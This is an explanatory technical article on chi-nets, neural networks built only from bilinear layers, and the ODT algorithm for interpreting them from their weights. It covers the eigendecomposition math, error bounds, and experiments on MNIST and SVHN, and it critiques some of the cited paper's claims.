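# χ-nets: deep tensor-network models that can be interpreted from their weights

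## Why can a bilinear layer be understood from its weights?

A χ-net ("Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable network") is a neural network built only from linear maps and multiplications. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* as a network whose trained weights researchers can analyze with linear algebra, without running any input through it. χ-nets are built from bilinear layers, which are older and simpler, and a single bilinear layer already has most of the properties that make a χ-net possible to analyze this way.

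The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their answers. A network passes a list of numbers (the pixels of an image, say) through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and then, in most designs, applies a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, so a network can work well without its makers knowing how. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. They describe the usual procedure as breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal, but even the first step is difficult.

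### What an activation function hides

A standard layer computes σ(Wx), where x is the input, W is the weight matrix and σ is an activation function that acts on each number separately. The best-known activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a neuron that outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂), raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x₂ is 5 but has no effect when x₂ is −5. The weight on x₁ is 1 in both cases, so the weight alone does not determine how much x₁ affects the output.

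Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, explains why a ReLU layer is hard to understand from its weights. The layer can be written as Wx multiplied, entry by entry, by a vector m(x) of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. Explaining the layer requires explaining m(x), but the only general way to get m(x) is to run the input through the layer, so the explanation is circular. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Decomposition*, similarly say that a ReLU has no meaning without an input.

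Much of the field therefore studies activations, the numbers that appear inside a network while it processes an input. Researchers record them over a large dataset and search for patterns, most often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few learned features. They then name each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest. This shows which features are present, but not how the weights built them or what the rest of the network does with them. As Sharkey and colleagues observe, activations interact with the mechanisms but are not the mechanisms, and the features found also depend on the dataset. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call such explanations correlational. A label can accurately describe the contexts in which a feature is active without showing what would change if the feature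 were off.

Some analysis from the trained weights alone is possible in ordinary networks. Liu and Deng predict which words a feature promotes by multiplying the feature's direction by the language model's output matrix, then check the prediction by deleting the feature during real runs. In 88–100% of paired comparisons, deleting the feature changed the predicted word's score more than deleting a matched control feature did. But this calculation follows the direct path from feature to output and skips the nonlinear layers in between. Extending it through those layers requires layers that can be analyzed algebraically.

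### The layer, its tensor and its eigenvectors

A bilinear layer applies two matrices to the same input and multiplies the results entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here ⊙ is the entry-by-entry product. Each factor is linear in x, but their product is quadratic, so doubling x quadruples the output. A bilinear layer is a gated linear unit, which many current language models use in their feed-forward layers, without the activation function. Removing that function has reduced accuracy only slightly in the language models tried so far.

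Write wₐ and vₐ for row a of the two matrices. Output number a is then

g(x)ₐ = (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = Σᵢⱼ wₐᵢ vₐⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

The coefficients bₐᵢⱼ = wₐᵢvₐⱼ form a tensor with three indices. (A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices; a vector has one and a matrix two.) This tensor describes the layer completely, whereas a ReLU layer has no comparable table of coefficients. Fixing the index a gives the interaction matrix of that output, whose entry in row i and column j is the weight of the product xᵢxⱼ. Often the quantity of interest is a weighted sum of the layer's outputs, such as the score a classifier gives to the digit 3. If the sum has weights u, the score's interaction matrix Q is the same weighted sum of the individual interaction matrices, and the score is xᵀQx.

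Half of the information in Q is redundant. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, only the sum Qᵢⱼ + Qⱼᵢ affects the output. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, (Q + Qᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (Q − Qᵀ)/2. For an antisymmetric matrix A, xᵀAx equals its own negative, so it is zero. Replacing Q with its symmetric part therefore doesn't change the layer's output.

So far the layer contains only products of pairs, with no way to use a single input or a constant. Appending a 1 to the input repairs this. The matrices gain one column each, holding the biases b and c, and the layer becomes

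(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx + b ⊙ c

The first term contains the products of pairs of inputs, the middle two are linear in x, and the last is a constant. The enlarged interaction matrix has the linear terms in its extra row and column and the constant in the corner, so the same analysis covers layers with biases.

What symmetry buys is a clean eigendecomposition. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. A real symmetric matrix always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and in terms of these

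xᵀQx = Σₖ λₖ (qₖ·x)²

Each term measures how far the input lies along one direction, squares the result and multiplies it by that direction's eigenvalue. There are no cross terms, so the directions can be studied separately and their contributions added. The formula is exact, and keeping only the terms whose eigenvalues are largest in magnitude gives the best approximation to Q with that number of terms.

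For example, a layer with two inputs, one output, and weights w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². Its raw interaction matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). Averaging this matrix with its transpose cancels the off-diagonal entries and leaves a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1. The eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. For the input (3, 2), the layer computes 5 × 1 = 5, and the eigenvector formula gives the same result, 9 − 4 = 5. The two inputs do not interact, although the raw weights make the neuron appear to depend on their sum and difference.

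A single neuron like this has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, (w·v ± |w||v|)/2. A digit's score adds up hundreds of neurons, so it can have hundreds of eigenvectors with eigenvalues of comparable size. The algebra guarantees that this list of eigenvectors exists, but only experiments on trained networks can show whether it is short enough to read and whether its entries mean anything to a person.

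### What trained networks look like

The idea of using bilinear layers for this purpose comes from a purely theoretical note by Sharkey. The note's main point is that a bilinear layer builds its output features as a sum of pairwise interactions between input features, whereas in a standard layer every input feature can affect what every other one does. Sharkey hoped this would extend an existing mathematical account of transformers, the architecture behind language models, to models with feed-forward layers. In August 2026, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues counted only "a handful of very recent works" that apply interpretability analysis to this kind of structure (*Tensor Methods for Language Models*).

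Pearce, Dooms, Sharkey and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiments in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). Each network had a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output. For each class, they took the output weights as u, computed Q, and mapped its eigenvectors back to pixels so they could be viewed as images.

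Many of the pictures are easy to recognise. The top MNIST eigenvectors show a whole digit or a stroke typical of it, and those for clothing show edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal top stroke at slightly different heights, and the next two respond to the bottom curve. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, which count against a 5, are harder to read. One of them matches an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have its bar. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary because its dot product with the image is squared. An image scores highly if it matches either the light regions or the dark regions, but matching both cancels out.

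The lists are also short. An earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), found that keeping only ten of the 300 eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The top eigenvectors were also stable across five training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 depending on the width of the network (1 would mean identical directions). *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) repeated the analysis on the same two datasets with a modified activation function put back into the layer. It found similar eigenvectors, although the decomposition is no longer exact with that function. All of these results are on easy data. Dooms and colleagues describe MNIST as solvable with a linear model, so the lists may be short as much because of the task as because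 of the layer.

A puzzle that Stephen Casper set for interpretability researchers is a better test, because it has a known answer. The task was to find the rule used by a network that sorts MNIST images into "true" and "false". An image counted as true if it closely resembled one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Earlier solvers needed the dataset, a hint and a combination of methods. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the target image, and the other eigenvalues were close to zero. This is strong evidence that the method can recover a real computation from weights alone, but they had to train their own network because the method does not work on the original one. The rule also suits the method about as well as any rule could,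 since a squared projection computes almost exactly whether an image resembles a picture or its negative.

How readable the eigenvectors are depends heavily on training. Without regularisation they put large values on stray pixels near the edge of the image, where digits hardly ever reach. Adding random noise to the training images removed these and made the pictures look like digits. Pearce and colleagues compared five noise levels, from none up to a norm of 1, which is about three times the norm of an average digit. Test accuracy went from 97.6% without noise to 98.1% at moderate levels and 97.2% at the highest, so a moderate amount was free and the cleanest pictures cost a little. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shortened the list of eigenvalues but hardly changed the pictures, and dropout did nothing visible. (On whether noise shortens the list as well they are inconsistent: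 the main text has it doing so, while the appendix measures the opposite.)

The method still works when the eigenvectors are ugly, because they correctly describe an overfitted network. Pearce and colleagues used them to build a pattern by hand, confined to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. When they added this pattern to test images, the unregularised network misclassified them. This links the eigenvectors to the network's behaviour, which nice pictures alone would not do.

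### A circuit for "not"

For language, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters on simple children's stories, replacing the usual feed-forward layers with bilinear ones. A middle layer has no class scores to use as u, so they took both the output directions and the input features from sparse autoencoders trained on the model's activations.

One output feature, which they say they cherry-picked, is active on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to follow. Its interaction matrix resembles an AND gate. Features for negation and features that promote negative words have strong interactions with each other and almost none with themselves, so it takes both to turn the output on. Two eigenvalues dominate, 0.62 and −0.66. That is the pattern one would expect, because the product of two quantities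 is a difference of two squares:

sn = ¼(s + n)² − ¼(s − n)²

The two squares cancel when only the sentiment s is present, but the positive square is larger when the negation n is also present. An estimate from the two eigenvectors alone correlates at 0.66 with the feature's real activation, and at 0.76 where the activation is large.

The circuit is only partly based on weights, which show how the features combine. The features came from data, and the result is sensitive to how they were obtained. In three language models of up to 335 million parameters, most output features correlated above 0.75 with an estimate from only two eigenvectors. But when the researchers varied the autoencoder's training time for one of these models, the average correlation was 0.17 after the shortest training and 0.59 after training sixteen times as long, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error barely changed.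 They interpreted this as a sign of convergence, and it could be, but it also means that a low-quality dictionary of features can make a simple layer look complicated.

### One layer, and a direction to start from

An eigenvector may not represent a single concept, because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular and the concepts a network uses may not be. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the three images that most strongly activated the top eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s, presumably because an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue cancels the mistake. The eigenvectors therefore have to be interpreted together.

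The larger obstacle is depth. The calculation needs a meaningful u, and inside a deep network only data supplies one. A singular value decomposition of the tensor, which finds its dominant directions, produces candidates for u without needing one first. On MNIST, the first candidate roughly separates digits with a strong vertical stroke from digits with a strong horizontal one. But the decomposition ranks directions by their size within that one layer, and a large direction may have little or no effect on later layers. Dooms and colleagues therefore write that they could not simply reuse the eigenvector method on several layers. The obvious extension is to start at the output and treat every eigenvector of one layer as a new u for the layer below. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg did this for a network with two bilinear layers, and warned that the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth.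 At a width of 300, each digit has 300 eigenvectors in the last layer, 90,000 in the one before it and 27 million in the one before that.

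## How does a χ-net join layers, and how does ODT find what matters?

Dooms and colleagues wanted to avoid lists of eigenvectors that multiply with depth, so they developed an algorithm that makes one list per layer, ranking directions by how much each contributes to the whole network. The algorithm is called ODT, short for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation. In a network with three layers of width 256, it ranks 256 directions at each of four places, about a thousand in all. They presented ODT in a short workshop paper at AAAI-25, a large AI conference, and call the results preliminary.

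### Copying and multiplying

A χ-net starts with a linear embedding, a matrix that turns the input into a vector of width h. Then come L layers, and finally a linear unembedding, which turns the last vector into outputs such as one score per class. Each layer copies its input and feeds both copies to a core, a three-index tensor f that is linear in each copy separately:

yₐ = Σᵢⱼ fₐᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

This is the bilinear layer again, with its tensor made symmetric after training so that the two copies are interchangeable.

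Treating copying as a separate step isolates all the nonlinearity. Copying turns x into the table of products xᵢxⱼ, and the core is linear in that table. Dooms and colleagues call this step a cloning operator, after the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, under which no linear operation can copy an arbitrary state.

Most deep networks rescale the numbers between layers to keep training stable, often by dividing each vector by its own length. This division would stop a χ-net from being a polynomial. Dooms and colleagues divide by a single average instead. After training, they multiply it into the neighbouring matrix, so that only linear maps and products remain.

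Each layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so L layers give products of 2ᴸ inputs. Without a constant, a three-layer network could compute only terms of degree exactly eight, which would fit most real problems poorly because simpler terms matter a great deal in them. Appending a 1 to the input fixes this, as it does for a single layer. A product of eight factors, five of which are 1, is a term of degree three, so the network can use every degree up to eight. It still cannot represent every polynomial of that degree, because its width limits how many different combinations it can hold.

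### The same network as a tree

The copying step saves work when the network runs, since the network computes each layer's output once and uses it twice. For analysis, it helps to replace the copying step with repeated cores. The top core then receives its two inputs from two identical instances of the core below, each of those receives its inputs from two more, and so on down. A three-layer network becomes a tree with one core at the top, two below it, four below those and eight embeddings at the bottom. All eight embeddings receive the same x.

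This tree contains no copying, so it is linear in each of its eight inputs. It is a tensor network, a large tensor stored as smaller tensors joined along shared indices called bonds. The size of a bond is the width of the layer there. Tree-shaped tensor networks are older than χ-nets. In *Learning with tree-based tensor formats*, Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil (2018) fitted them to data and described them as deep neural networks with multilinear maps in place of activation functions. Their trees give each leaf a different variable and each node its own weights, whereas a χ-net gives every leaf the whole input and uses identical cores within each level.

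The tree represents a single tensor with one index for the output and eight for the inputs. At width 256 and with ten outputs, that tensor has 10 × 256⁸ entries, or about 1.8 × 10²⁰, while the three layers store fewer than 400,000 weights. Nobody builds the full tensor, but *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) points out that quantities that depend on all of it, such as its norm, can be computed from the tree. The paper uses such quantities to compare networks, and ODT uses them to rank directions.

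### Orthogonalisation: from the input up

ODT adapts the hierarchical singular value decomposition (SVD), which Grasedyck developed in *Hierarchical Singular Value Decomposition of Tensors* (2009) to compress large tensors in numerical mathematics. The hierarchical version extends ordinary SVD from ranking the directions of one matrix to ranking those at every bond of a tree.

ODT can't rely on the size of a weight, which means little by itself. If one layer's outputs grow by a factor of 10 and the next core, which takes them as both of its inputs, shrinks by a factor of 100, the network computes the same function. More generally, inserting any invertible matrix into a bond leaves the function unchanged as long as the next core undoes it on both inputs.

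The first step removes most of this freedom. ODT flattens a core into a matrix with h rows, one per output, and h² columns. The RQ decomposition then factors this matrix as RQ, where R is a small square matrix and Q has perpendicular rows of length 1. ODT keeps Q as the new core and multiplies R into the core above, once for each of that core's two inputs. It starts at the embedding, works upwards, and multiplies the last R into the unembedding. Each move only shifts a factor across a bond, so the network's outputs stay the same.

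Afterwards every core has perpendicular rows of length 1, so the Frobenius norm of the full tensor (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) equals the norm of the unembedding. In the example above, the norm of a tensor with 10²⁰ entries can be computed from 2,560 numbers.

### Diagonalisation: from the output down

Cutting the tree at one bond turns the full tensor into an enormous matrix, with the inputs below the cut on one side and everything else on the other. Its SVD would give the ranking Dooms and colleagues wanted, which orders the directions at the cut by how much of the whole tensor passes through each. The matrix is far too large to decompose, but after the first step, everything below the cut has perpendicular unit rows, so the ranking depends only on an h × h Gram matrix of dot products between the parts of the network attached to the cut from above.

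At the last bond the Gram matrix is uᵀu, where u is the unembedding after the first step. If G is the Gram matrix above a core f, the one below it is

G′ᵢⱼ = Σₐₘₖ fₐᵢₖ Gₐₘ fₘⱼₖ

Index k belongs to the core's other input. The sum over k is this simple because everything beneath that input also has perpendicular unit rows, so multiplying it by its transpose gives the identity. A symmetric core has the same Gram matrix at both inputs, so all the repeated instances of a layer share one matrix. Grasedyck and Löbbert (2017), in *Distributed Hierarchical SVD in the Hierarchical Tucker Format*, give the same recursion for general trees, where each node needs its own Gram matrix.

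ODT then computes the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of each Gram matrix. Each eigenvalue is the square of a singular value of the enormous matrix. Removing a direction with eigenvalue λ at one instance of the bond changes the full tensor by √λ. The eigenvalues at any bond add up to the squared norm of the full tensor, so if they add up to 1, a direction with eigenvalue 0.2 accounts for a fifth of the squared norm.

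### Truncation, and what it costs to run

In the last step, ODT keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues at each bond and drops the rest. It multiplies the kept eigenvectors into the output of the core below and both inputs of the core above, which makes the layer narrower. If ODT keeps all the eigenvectors, it only changes the coordinates, and the network computes the same function. The Gram matrices are diagonal in the new coordinates, but the cores need not be.

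In general, the truncated network does not keep its perpendicular unit rows, although Dooms and colleagues write that it does. Grasedyck and Löbbert warn of the same problem in the older method. For example, a core with the single output (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 has a row of length 1, but if truncation removes x₂ below it, the remaining row has length 1/√2. This does no harm in a single run, because ODT computes every Gram matrix before it removes anything. A second run would have to start with orthogonalisation again.

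The running time of ODT is O(L·h⁴), so it grows in proportion to depth and increases sixteenfold when the width doubles. Because the tree repeats the same weights, ODT only has to handle each layer once. The general method takes time proportional to the number of leaves, which is 2ᴸ for a χ-net.

According to Dooms and colleagues, memory is the tighter limit for wide models. A bilinear layer stores two h × h matrices, but ODT has to write out the layer's full core, which has h³ entries. At width 256, each core has about 17 million entries. At width 4,096, it has about 69 billion, which take up 275 gigabytes at four bytes each.

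Faster related methods exist, but they solve a different problem. In *An Efficient Randomized Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition*, Leys, Meerbergen and colleagues (2026) still use Grasedyck's algorithm as their baseline, and their own algorithm runs at least eight times as fast on data from a fluid simulation. However, it starts from a tensor with all its entries written out, which a χ-net never has.

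### A two-layer example

In an example network with two inputs, an identity embedding and no constant, layer 1 outputs (x₁², 10x₂²). Layer 2 squares the first output and does not use the second, so the network computes x₁⁴.

Layer 1's core has two perpendicular rows, of lengths 1 and 10, so an SVD of that layer alone ranks the second output first, by 10 to 1. But layer 2 never uses the second output, so if only the top direction were kept, the network would output zero for every input.

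ODT first moves the lengths 1 and 10 from layer 1 into layer 2, so layer 1 now outputs (x₁², x₂²). Layer 2 is unchanged because the factor of 10 multiplies a weight of zero. Its interaction matrix is diag(1, 0). The Gram matrix above it is 1, so the recursion multiplies diag(1, 0) by its transpose and gives diag(1, 0) at the bond between the layers. The unused direction has eigenvalue zero, so ODT removes it without error. One more step down gives diag(1, 0) at the input too, which shows that the network does not depend on x₂.

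A small change to the example shows that ODT accounts for size as well as use. Suppose layer 2 also adds the square of the second number, with a weight of 0.01. The factor of 10 becomes 100 when squared, and 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the network now computes x₁⁴ + x₂⁴. The Gram matrix is the identity, and the two directions tie, as they should. The eigenvectors are then no longer unique, because any two perpendicular directions are eigenvectors of the identity. ODT could return the sum and difference of the two numbers, even though the formula keeps them separate. Nearly equal eigenvalues cause a milder version of this problem, since a small change in the weights can rotate the eigenvectors a long way.

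### How far the guarantee reaches

The error bound for the hierarchical SVD also applies to ODT. Truncating one instance of a bond causes a squared error equal to the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. With several truncations, the total squared error is at most the sum of the individual squared errors. To see why, consider two projections P and Q applied to a tensor A. The error A − PQA splits into two perpendicular parts, A − PA and P(A − QA), and the norm of the second is at most that of A − QA. The same argument extends to any number of projections.

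A three-layer tree has fifteen bonds, counting repeats: one at the top, then two, four and eight. If D₁ to D₄ are the sums of the eigenvalues discarded at the four bonds of the network, counted from the embedding up, the squared error in the full tensor is at most

8D₁ + 4D₂ + 2D₃ + D₄

L layers give 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 bonds, so the relative error of the tensor stays below ε if the discarded eigenvalues at each bond make up no more than ε²/(2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1) of the total. Grelier and colleagues state the condition in this form for general trees. Under this condition, with three layers and an error of 10%, ODT may discard only one part in 1,500 at each bond.

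Grasedyck's own result compares the truncated tensor's error with the smallest error that any tensor with the same bond sizes could achieve. For a tensor with d indices, the truncated tensor's error is at most √(2d − 3) times that minimum, as *An Introduction to Hierarchical (H-) Rank and TT-Rank of Tensors with Examples* (Grasedyck and Hackbusch, 2011) restates it. A χ-net's tensor has 2ᴸ input indices and one output index, so 2d − 3 equals 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1, the same count as before. For three layers, the factor is √15, or about 3.9. It grows exponentially with depth, so the bound is much less useful for deep networks.

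Dooms and colleagues print the condition differently. They compare the squared Frobenius norms of the Gram matrices before and after truncation. The squared Frobenius norm of a Gram matrix is the sum of its *squared* eigenvalues, so this comparison understates the loss from discarding many small eigenvalues. Suppose that a bond has one eigenvalue of 1 and ten of 0.1, and ODT discards the ten. The loss is 9% (0.1 out of 1.1) by the printed measure but 50% (1 out of 2) by the standard one, which corresponds to a relative error of 71% in the tensor. If this happens at the last bond of a one-layer network, the printed condition bounds the error at 52%, so the guarantee is wrong as printed. In a three-layer network, replacing the ten eigenvalues with a hundred of 0.01 would give a printed bound of 39% and an actual error of at least 71%.

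This looks like a slip of notation. Replacing the squared norm with the sum of the eigenvalues corrects the condition and doesn't change the ranking of the directions. Dooms and colleagues also call the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix "singular values", but they are the squares of singular values. Squares fall off faster, so plotting them next to the singular values of an ordinary SVD can mislead.

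Even the corrected guarantee is about the weight tensor, and two different tensors can compute the same function. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that only the part of the tensor that is symmetric in all of its input indices affects the output. Making each core symmetric does not isolate that part. For example, suppose layer 1 outputs (x₁², x₂², x₁x₂), and the rest of the network multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the square of the third. The output, x₁²x₂² − (x₁x₂)², is zero for every input, but the weight tensor is nonzero. The Gram matrix between the layers has three eigenvalues of ¼, so ODT would rank all three directions as equally important.

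The tensor error only loosely limits how far the outputs can move. In a network with L layers, the output for an input x changes by at most the tensor error multiplied by the 2ᴸ-th power of |x|, the input's length. With three layers the exponent is eight, so doubling the input's length makes the bound 256 times larger. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, to future work.

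Such a bound would also have to take the data into account, and ODT uses no data. If a direction depends on pixels that are blank in every real image, its eigenvalue can be large even though removing it would change no prediction. A direction with small weights can also strongly affect predictions if nearly every real input has a large component along it.

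## What did the experiments find, and how much accuracy is lost?

The error bounds for ODT are too loose to predict how a truncated network will perform on real inputs, so Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on a small image classifier. They used SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 digits cropped from Google Street View photographs of house numbers. SVHN is harder than MNIST, and a linear model gets only 23% of the images right.

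The images were converted to greyscale, and random noise with a norm of 0.3 was added. The network had an embedding of width 256, three bilinear layers with biases and the foldable normalisation, and an unembedding with ten outputs. It reached 85.4% accuracy on the test images.

The paper says that noise was the only regularisation, but its listed settings include a weight decay of 1.0. Weight decay leaves single-layer networks with fewer non-negligible eigenvalues, so some of the simplicity reported may come from how the networks were trained.

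### Removing directions

ODT could remove about 70% of the 1,024 directions at the network's four bonds, leaving roughly 300, with no loss of accuracy. Removing about 90%, which left roughly 100, caused a small loss.

Part of this reduction follows from the architecture. The last bond feeds only ten class scores, so its Gram matrix has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues. Its other 246 directions, about a quarter of the network's total, can be removed without error whatever the network has learned. If the 70% counts all four bonds equally, ODT also removed about 60% of the directions at the other three, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

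The loss behaves more strangely than the accuracy, dipping when about 90% of the directions have been removed and then rising steeply. Dooms and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the network has a backbone that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations, so that removing part of the tail destabilises the network but removing all of it helps. Truncation may also simply make the network less overconfident, which would lower the loss because it penalises confident mistakes heavily, while accuracy counts all mistakes the same. If shrinking the full network's scores lowered the loss by as much, reduced overconfidence would be enough to explain the dip.

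### Two nearly linear layers

Dooms and colleagues also computed each bond's effective dimension, a soft count of the directions in use. They compared ODT with an ordinary SVD of each layer by itself.

| Bond | ODT | SVD of single layers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 2.1 | 83.4 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 3.3 | 165.9 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 13.3 | 100.5 |
| Layer 3 to unembedding | 5.7 | 229.2 |

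No layer looks simple by itself. The simplicity appears only when the ranking takes the rest of the network into account.

The low values at the first two bonds come mostly from the constant 1 that the network receives along with the pixels. ODT does not treat the constant specially, but it came out as a separate direction anyway. Products with the constant make up about 90% of the norm of the cores in layers 1 and 2. Multiplying a feature by a constant is a linear operation, so these two layers mostly compute weighted sums. Layer 3 is denser and combines many features. Without the constant, Dooms and colleagues find an effective dimension of about 14 "for all layers", which they take to be the intrinsic dimension of the dataset. (It can't be 14 at the last bond, which has at most ten directions in use.)

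A rough calculation supports the paper's interpretation. If layers 1 and 2 were exactly linear and layer 3 only multiplied pairs of features, using 14 directions equally, each product would involve pixels at two of the tree's eight leaves and the constant at the other six. The constant would then carry three-quarters of the squared norm at the lowest bond and half at the next, which the tree repeats four times. A common formula for effective dimension, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues, gives 1.8, 3.7 and 14 for the first three bonds of this hypothetical network, close to the measured 2.1, 3.3 and 13.3.

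The match depends on using the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. With their square roots, the singular values, the first bond of the imaginary network would score 7.5 instead of 1.8. Dooms and colleagues do not say which they used for the SVD column. If they used singular values there, the table exaggerates the contrast with SVD, although a large gap would remain.

The 90% figure describes only the weights. If typical feature values are well above 1, products of two features affect the output more than you would expect from their weights. Deleting those products from layers 1 and 2 and measuring the accuracy again would test this directly, but Dooms and colleagues do not report such a test.

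### Tracing digits back to pixels

Because the network is nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues could turn the last layer's eigenvectors into pictures. They computed each digit's eigenvectors for layer 3 as in a single-layer network, then carried them back to the pixels as if the layers below were linear. The top eigenvector usually looks like a typical example of the digit, and the second shows its most prominent stroke. Negative eigenvectors tend to show a stroke that would turn the digit into another one, such as a stroke that closes the top of a 5 and makes it look like a 9.

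Dooms and colleagues used these pictures to explain why the network correctly classified a 3 that looks a lot like a 9. The feature with the largest positive contribution was one for the digit 9, but many smaller negative contributions lowered the score for 9, and 3 won narrowly. Looking only at the strongest feature would have suggested the wrong answer, so a short explanation can be misleading even for this simple network. They also don't report how closely scores rebuilt from the traced features match the network's real scores.

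The experiment provides little evidence about how well people can interpret nonlinear interactions across several layers, which are the main thing a χ-net adds to a single bilinear layer. The network gained little from its depth here, since a one-layer χ-net reached 83.8% accuracy and two more layers added only 1.6 percentage points. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single bilinear layer without biases on about 73,000 greyscale SVHN images, and it reached 83–85% validation accuracy. One layer may be enough because house numbers can be lighter or darker than their background, and a squared projection, unlike a linear model, scores both alike.

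The experiments showed that a three-layer network is almost shallow, which the SVD of single layers did not reveal. But the tracing method works because of that shallowness. Dooms and colleagues concede that deeper models may contain complex interactions across layers that will be harder to interpret.

### "Equal accuracy"

The abstract of their paper states that χ-nets keep "equal accuracy" compared with ordinary networks. The appendix has a table of test accuracies that shows a consistent gap:

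| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

The χ-net makes 12–16% more mistakes than a ReLU network at every depth, and it needs four layers to match a ReLU network with two. With about 26,000 test images, the sampling error of each accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points, so the choice of test images does not explain the gap. Variation between training runs might explain some of it, but the table gives no error bars. The appendix describes the result as "near-accuracy parity", which is fairer than the description in the abstract.

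Longer training may not help. Dooms and colleagues found that ReLU networks benefit from more passes over the data, while χ-nets sometimes do not.

Abohwo and Mosen found a similar gap on one of their two image datasets. They compared the bilinear layer with gated linear units that keep an activation function. These included SwiGLU, which is common in current language models and uses Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. On MNIST, all the versions finished within 0.2 points of each other. On Fashion-MNIST, the bilinear network averaged 84.6% over five runs, compared with 86.8% for SwiGLU and 84.2% for a layer gated with ReLU. SwiGLU had already passed the bilinear network's final accuracy halfway through training.

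They blame the squaring. The square of a small number has a very small gradient and the square of a large number has a very large one, and both make training harder. Their remedy, Signed Quadratic Shrink, applies this function to one of the two factors:

σ(x) = (x − c·sgn(x)) / (1 + λ|x|)

With the chosen settings, c = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, the function is close to x for moderately small inputs and levels off at 2 for large ones. For large inputs, the layer's output therefore grows linearly instead of quadratically. This raised accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 86.2%, closing about 70% of the gap to SwiGLU. But with the division, the layer is no longer a polynomial, so ODT would not apply.

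Other researchers have tried polynomial networks on harder image tasks. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) describes two earlier designs, MONet and DTTN, as highly accurate without extensive use of activation functions, and uses none in its own layers. Its models follow a general design for vision models that works well even when simple averaging is used to mix information across the image. This suggests that the overall structure matters more than the choice of mixing operation, so good results from these models do not show that a plain stack of bilinear layers would do as well.

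### Language models

The evidence is more favourable for language, though it comes from models that are not χ-nets. Dooms and colleagues cite a finding by Pearce and colleagues that small transformers trained on children's stories are 6% less sample-efficient with bilinear layers than with SwiGLU layers. After the same number of passes over the data, the bilinear version had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU version 1.321. The SwiGLU version needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear version's final loss.

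When Pearce and colleagues gave each model the same training time instead, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. The bilinear layer needs less computation, so it processes more data in that time. They note that better-optimised code could change this result. Abohwo and Mosen also found almost no difference on the same kind of stories, with final losses between 1.902 and 1.907 for all five of their versions.

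An existing model can also be converted. Swish is x·sigmoid(βx), which becomes linear when β is zero, so Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to zero in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data without the change, which means its perplexity was about 5% higher. The gap was still shrinking, and they had tried only one schedule for lowering β.

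All these models keep ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that lets each position in a text use information from other positions. Attention computes a score by comparing a "query" vector from one position with a "key" vector from another, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Softmax is not a polynomial, so a model that uses it is not a tensor network, even if every other layer is bilinear.

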